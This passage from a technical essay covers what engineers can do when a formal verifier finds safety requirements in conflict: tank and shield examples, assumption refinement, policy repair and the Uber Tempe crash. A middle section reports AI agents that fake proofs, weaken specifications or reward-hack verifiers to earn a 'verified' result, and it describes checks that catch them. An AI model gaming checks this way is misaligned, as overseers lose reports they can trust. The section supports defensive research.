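| Shrink the uncertainty set | Assume a sensitivity of 1.3 to 1.8 milligrams instead of 1 to 2 | Keeps it only if evidence rules out the values removed |
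| Add an assumption about the environment | Assume the town never draws more than 7,000 litres a day | Changes it: nothing holds on days when the assumption fails |
| Relax a requirement | Let the tank run dry now and then | Changes it: the system may do things it could not do before |

Repairing the policy helps only when the verifier has rejected one particular policy. If a search has found that no policy works in the model, the designers have to change the model first.

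The fifth and sixth responses can be equivalent, since removing a candidate from U means assuming that it is false. An assumption at least appears in the statement of the guarantee, where others can question it. If someone later proves the assumption, as the termination tool for the elevator does with its added facts, it becomes a refinement and the original guarantee holds again.

### The tank that was dry half the time

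The tank with levels 0 to 9 shows how much protection a system can lose when a requirement is weakened slightly. With all the allowed levels in one group, the verifier found no policy that avoided both running dry and overflowing. Suppose the engineers keep the overflow requirement but let the tank run dry, as long as it is never dry for two steps in a row.

The verifier now finds a policy. In the model, filling from the allowed group could still cause an overflow, so the policy has to drain whenever the level is allowed and fill only when the tank is dry. From level 4, the real tank drains to 0 in four steps and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. It is then empty at every second step, although the engineers had agreed only to an occasional empty tank.

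No other policy passes in this model. A smaller concession, such as "dry at most one step in ten", would fail because the model's environment can empty the tank after every drain. The split into 1–4 and 5–8 adds one group to the model and allows a policy that never lets the tank run dry.

### Penalties in place of limits

Engineers can also weaken a requirement without rewriting it, by turning a limit into a penalty. The computer then looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty. This search always returns a policy, so it never reports a conflict.

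Suppose each dry step carries a penalty of 1 point and each overflow a penalty of 10. In the coarse model of the tank, the policy with the lowest worst-case penalty is the same one that empties the real tank every second step, though this time no one has decided to permit an empty tank.

Replacing a requirement with a penalty can also produce a policy that violates it, even when the exact model shows that it is feasible. Suppose the goal is to minimize points, and each fill adds 3 points for electricity. Keeping the tank between levels 4 and 5 takes a fill every second step, which averages 1.5 points a step. Draining at every step adds only the 1-point penalty for a dry tank, so the policy with the fewest points leaves the tank permanently empty. A penalty above 1.5 points per dry step would prevent this, but the designer has to know that threshold, which rises with the price of electricity.

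### Assumptions that make a specification easy to meet

Computer scientists who synthesise programs often write a specification as assumptions about the environment and guarantees from the system. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019), in *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications*, use a restricted part of LTL called GR(1), for which the search for a program takes polynomial time. When no program can meet the guarantees, several tools add assumptions until one can:

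1. Find a counterstrategy for the environment.
2. Generate an assumption that rules it out.
3. Search again, and repeat if there is still no program.

The loop resembles CEGAR but has no replay step, because a tool for refining assumptions usually has no detailed model of the environment. The tool adds an assumption that rules out a counterstrategy whether or not the real environment could carry it out, so engineers have to judge whether the assumption is true.

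One example in the paper is a controller that manages access to shared data. The environment can request access and can send a "clear" signal. The controller can grant access and can mark the data as valid. These three requirements cause the trouble:

- The controller must not grant access at the step after a clear signal or another grant.
- The data must not count as valid while the clear signal is on.
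- Again and again, there must be a step with both a grant and valid data.

If the clear signal stays on forever, the data are never valid and the third requirement fails. An existing tool first assumes that the signal is off infinitely often. This is not enough, because the signal can still alternate between on and off, which makes valid data impossible in the "on" steps and a grant impossible in the "off" steps. The tool then also assumes that the signal is off at every step that follows one with invalid data, and this makes the specification feasible.

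The second assumption is enough by itself, so the first restricts the environment for no benefit. Cavezza and colleagues wrote an algorithm that removes such redundant assumptions. It records which counterstrategies each assumption rules out and deletes an assumption if the others already rule out all the same ones.

The remaining assumption is still strong. The controller can use it by marking the data as invalid for two consecutive steps, which forces the clear signal off long enough for the controller to make a grant with valid data. If the real environment sends clear signals regardless of the validity mark, the assumption is false and the third requirement may fail.

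According to Cavezza and colleagues, each branch of the search keeps adding assumptions until it finds a solution or the assumptions contradict one another. No environment satisfies contradictory assumptions, so every policy satisfies the weakened requirement A ⟹ Φ, including one that never grants a request. A tool that did not check for contradictions would therefore report success.

Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, warn that older tools rely on users to guess which variables cause the conflict, and that a poor guess restricts the environment more than necessary. Their method uses Craig interpolation to derive the assumption from the conflict itself. Researchers in this field look for the weakest assumption that works, because the controller is then correct in the widest range of environments, but that assumption can still be false.

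### Steps deleted without proof

A modeller who deletes a step from the model also makes an assumption, but the specification does not record it. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose such restrictions and a solver checks them. The system verifies a program one function at a time. For each function, a language model writes a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs.

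One function reads four bytes from memory, starting at a given address. Its first precondition requires only that the address is not empty. The solver finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available, and the model then changes the precondition to require four readable bytes. The change removes the counterexample, but it would also remove one caused by a real fault in the function. Sun and colleagues point out that the solver cannot distinguish the two cases, because its query includes the function but not the code that calls it.

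They therefore set four conditions for a new restriction:

- It excludes the counterexample.
- At least one input still satisfies it.
- Any other counterexample that it excludes has also turned out to be spurious.
- No caller in the program can supply an input that violates it.

The system enforces the third condition only partly, because a restriction may exclude counterexamples that the solver never listed. The fourth condition serves the same purpose as CEGAR's replay. In a test on a small operating system written largely with AI, Sun and colleagues report that these checks rejected 95 proposed restrictions in 611 rounds of refinement. Without the checks, some of those restrictions could have removed real faults from the analysis. An accepted restriction covers only the callers in the source code, so a new program that calls the four-byte function with a shorter block of memory can still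 make it read out of bounds.

### AI agents that change the task

*TLA-Verus* (2026) distinguishes between changing the task and faking the proof, both of which an AI agent may do to get a "verified" message. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, lets an author declare a fact without proving it. An agent can declare something false, from which every other statement follows, and Verus will report no errors.

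In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents resort to such tricks. They gave agents 43 software projects with 2,705 requirements in total and asked for programs with Lean proofs. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87 per cent of the requirements. The grader rejected 14 per cent of the rest as cheating, or about 2 per cent of all the requirements. A language model made some of these judgements, so a few may be wrong.

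The figure covers only faked proofs. The grader copies the agent's permitted work into a fresh version of the project, so editing a requirement has no effect. The study therefore does not show how often agents would weaken a requirement if they could.

Agents have more room to weaken a requirement when they write the formal requirements themselves. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) examines five faulty Python programs that its own system wrongly verified. In three cases, the system had restricted the inputs more than the original program did. One program reads groups of brackets separated by spaces, and its faulty version fails on empty strings and strings with stray spaces. The system's version of the task assumed that the input was never empty and had no stray spaces, so its proof was valid but did not cover any input that exposed the fault.

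In a fourth case, the system copied the program's fault into the requirement. The program should have returned the largest number in a list but returned one more than that. The system defined "largest" by copying the program's loop, so the proof showed only that the program matched that copy.

Training can reinforce this behaviour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that earned full reward from the verifier without writing the intended algorithm, in some cases by calling a helper function that already contained the answer. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for "ensures true", which every program meets, or for "requires false", which no input satisfies. Otherwise a trivial requirement that passes could score higher than a meaningful one that fails.

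Some requirements are too weak before an agent sees them. Bursuc checked a small random sample of successful proofs by hand. About 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications with translation errors. Roughly a quarter of the proofs in the sample therefore proved something other than the intended property, though most of the agents involved had done nothing wrong.

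A program can catch edits to the code or requirements by comparing the finished work with the original. *SeVerus* (2026) accepts a proof only if the executable code is identical byte for byte, every requirement is unchanged and the proof contains no unproved assumptions. This comparison can't detect a requirement that was too weak from the start. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification failed to require that each operation happen exactly once, although the program did ensure this. *DafnyCert* tests whether a specification allows only one output for each input.

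That test suits a function such as sorting a list, but safety requirements usually permit many policies. The tank, for example, may fill or drain at any middle level. An engineer can instead submit a policy that should fail, such as one that always drains the tank, and check that the verifier rejects it.

Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a set of requirements conflicts, so an agent given an impossible task does not have to choose between failing and cheating. The proof must show that each requirement can be met on its own but that no program meets them all. Proofs of this kind and two related kinds exposed several errors in the benchmark that human reviewers had missed.

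### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had designed the vehicle to delay emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second. During that second it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

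| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each change discarded her earlier positions |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and suppressed braking, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 | Suppression ended, an alert sounded and the vehicle began to slow gradually |
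| 0.02 | The operator began to steer, at 39 miles an hour |

Uber faced a similar choice with its self-driving vehicle, though without a formal verifier. The vehicle had to avoid both collisions and needless hard braking, but perception errors made these requirements seem to conflict more often than they did. Uber responded by relaxing the collision-avoidance requirement for one second.

The delay was one of several causes. Uber's software did not consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road, so its model left out a real behaviour and was not an over-approximation. The system was also designed not to brake hard when braking could reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and that operator was streaming a television show. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two radar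 systems might interfere with each other.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian at 31 to 35 miles an hour instead of 39 if it had braked up to its own limits as soon as it detected the emergency. Most of the opportunity to slow down was lost before that, when the system had detected her but was predicting her path wrongly.

The NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It objected that the suppression removed a layer of protection, especially when combined with the rule against braking to soften a collision.

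Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop, so this does not show what would happen at 45. Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

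### Explaining the conflict and repairing the policy

A short explanation of a conflict can prevent a hasty concession. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for the simplest plan that defeats a shield, the component that blocks unsafe actions. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the shield answers with a whole number y, under two requirements:

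- If x is below 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step.
- If x is 2 or more, y must be less than x at the same step.

Their program searches for a sequence of values for x that breaks a requirement whatever values y takes. It finds no one-step sequence, but with two steps it finds x = 1 followed by x = 2. At the second step, y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2.

An engineer can check this explanation quickly. If x can never rise from 1 to 2 in the real system, the counterexample is spurious. The engineer can also check whether y has to be a whole number. If the device accepts fractions, a shield that always outputs 1.5 meets both requirements, and the conflict came from declaring y as an integer.

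Any plan the program finds proves a conflict in the model. If it finds none within the chosen number of steps, it returns "uncertain". Rodríguez and colleagues have a second version for environments that can win only by reacting to what the shield does.

When a verifier rejects a particular policy, the engineer may be able to change the policy and keep the requirement. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this for controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take one fixed action in each:

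1. The program calculates an over-approximation of the states that the system can reach at each step.
2. If these include an unsafe state, it looks for other actions that avoid the danger from every state in the group.
3. If there are none, the mistake happened earlier, so it goes back one step and looks for a longer safe continuation.
4. A solver combines the repairs into one policy that stays close to the original.

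If two repairs need different actions in the same cell, the program looks further back for an earlier change that avoids the conflict without relaxing any requirement.

Kresse and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated car that had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs but failed verification. Changing the action in 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough for a proof. They do not know whether these cells contained rare real dangers or false alarms. This matters little, because the repair was small and the requirement did not have to be weakened.

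Repairing five cruise controllers that had to avoid hitting the car in front also raised their average score on the driving task from 2,434 to 3,861. When all the states that make a crash unavoidable were known, the repair changed about 8 per cent of the controller's actions, whereas retraining one of these controllers until it passed changed about 97 per cent.

Kresse and colleagues' program returns "unknown" if it finds no repair. An exhaustive search finds any repair that the program's over-approximation can certify, but a safe policy may exist that the over-approximation cannot certify. The test systems had few variables.

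Changing the policy can reduce performance. When Ye and colleagues let agents write their own programs, in five cases the agents replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one. They proved all 250 requirements in these cases, compared with 201 for the supplied algorithms. The new programs behaved correctly but ran less efficiently.

### When weakening is the right choice

Some requirements are stricter than necessary. The 16-metre stopping distance for the warehouse vehicle described earlier is an example if the three teams' errors are independent. Relaxing it to 13.5 metres then removes a margin that no one intended.

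Waiting for a better model can also do harm. A patient whose safe dose is in dispute goes without treatment while the teams argue, and a town with no approved pumping policy still needs water. Needless hard braking, which Uber wanted to prevent, can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. In such cases, temporarily weakening a requirement may be safer than waiting.

Andrew considers robots that no longer meet their original requirements after damage or a change in their surroundings. An attempt to prove the original requirement then fails, as it should, but a weaker version may still hold. Operators and regulators can use the weaker version to decide what the robot may safely do. Andrew's research aims to derive such versions automatically and keep them strong enough to be useful.

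Finally, endless refinement can hide a real conflict. In the robot-repair problem mentioned earlier, no policy existed, and a tool that kept refining its model never detected this. An engineering team can make the same mistake if it blames every failure on the model. Searching an optimistic model as well guards against this.

### Checks before a requirement yields

The following order puts the responses that keep the guarantee first:

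1. Establish what the tool reported. "Unknown" calls for more time or a different method, and a "no" about one policy calls for another policy or a repair.
2. Ask for the shortest available counterstrategy and go through it with someone who knows the real system. If the real environment cannot carry it out, correct the model at that point.
3. Search an optimistic model, which may prove the conflict real, and search again under full information, which shows whether a better sensor or measurement could help.
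4. Let the policy use every measurement it will have in operation, and refine the model within a time limit set beforehand.
5. If a missing fact causes the conflict, compare the cost of finding it out with the harm that the weaker requirement would allow.
6. List every assumption, penalty and deleted step that anyone has added since the first attempt, with the evidence for each. Confirm that the assumptions can all be true together, that the requirements still match the original text and that a deliberately bad policy still fails.
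7. If a requirement still has to yield, leave the decision to the people whom it protects or who answer for their safety, and not to the team or AI agent that needs the proof. Relax it as little as possible, and calculate from the best available model how often the new policy would break the original requirement. For the tank, that calculation would have given every second step.
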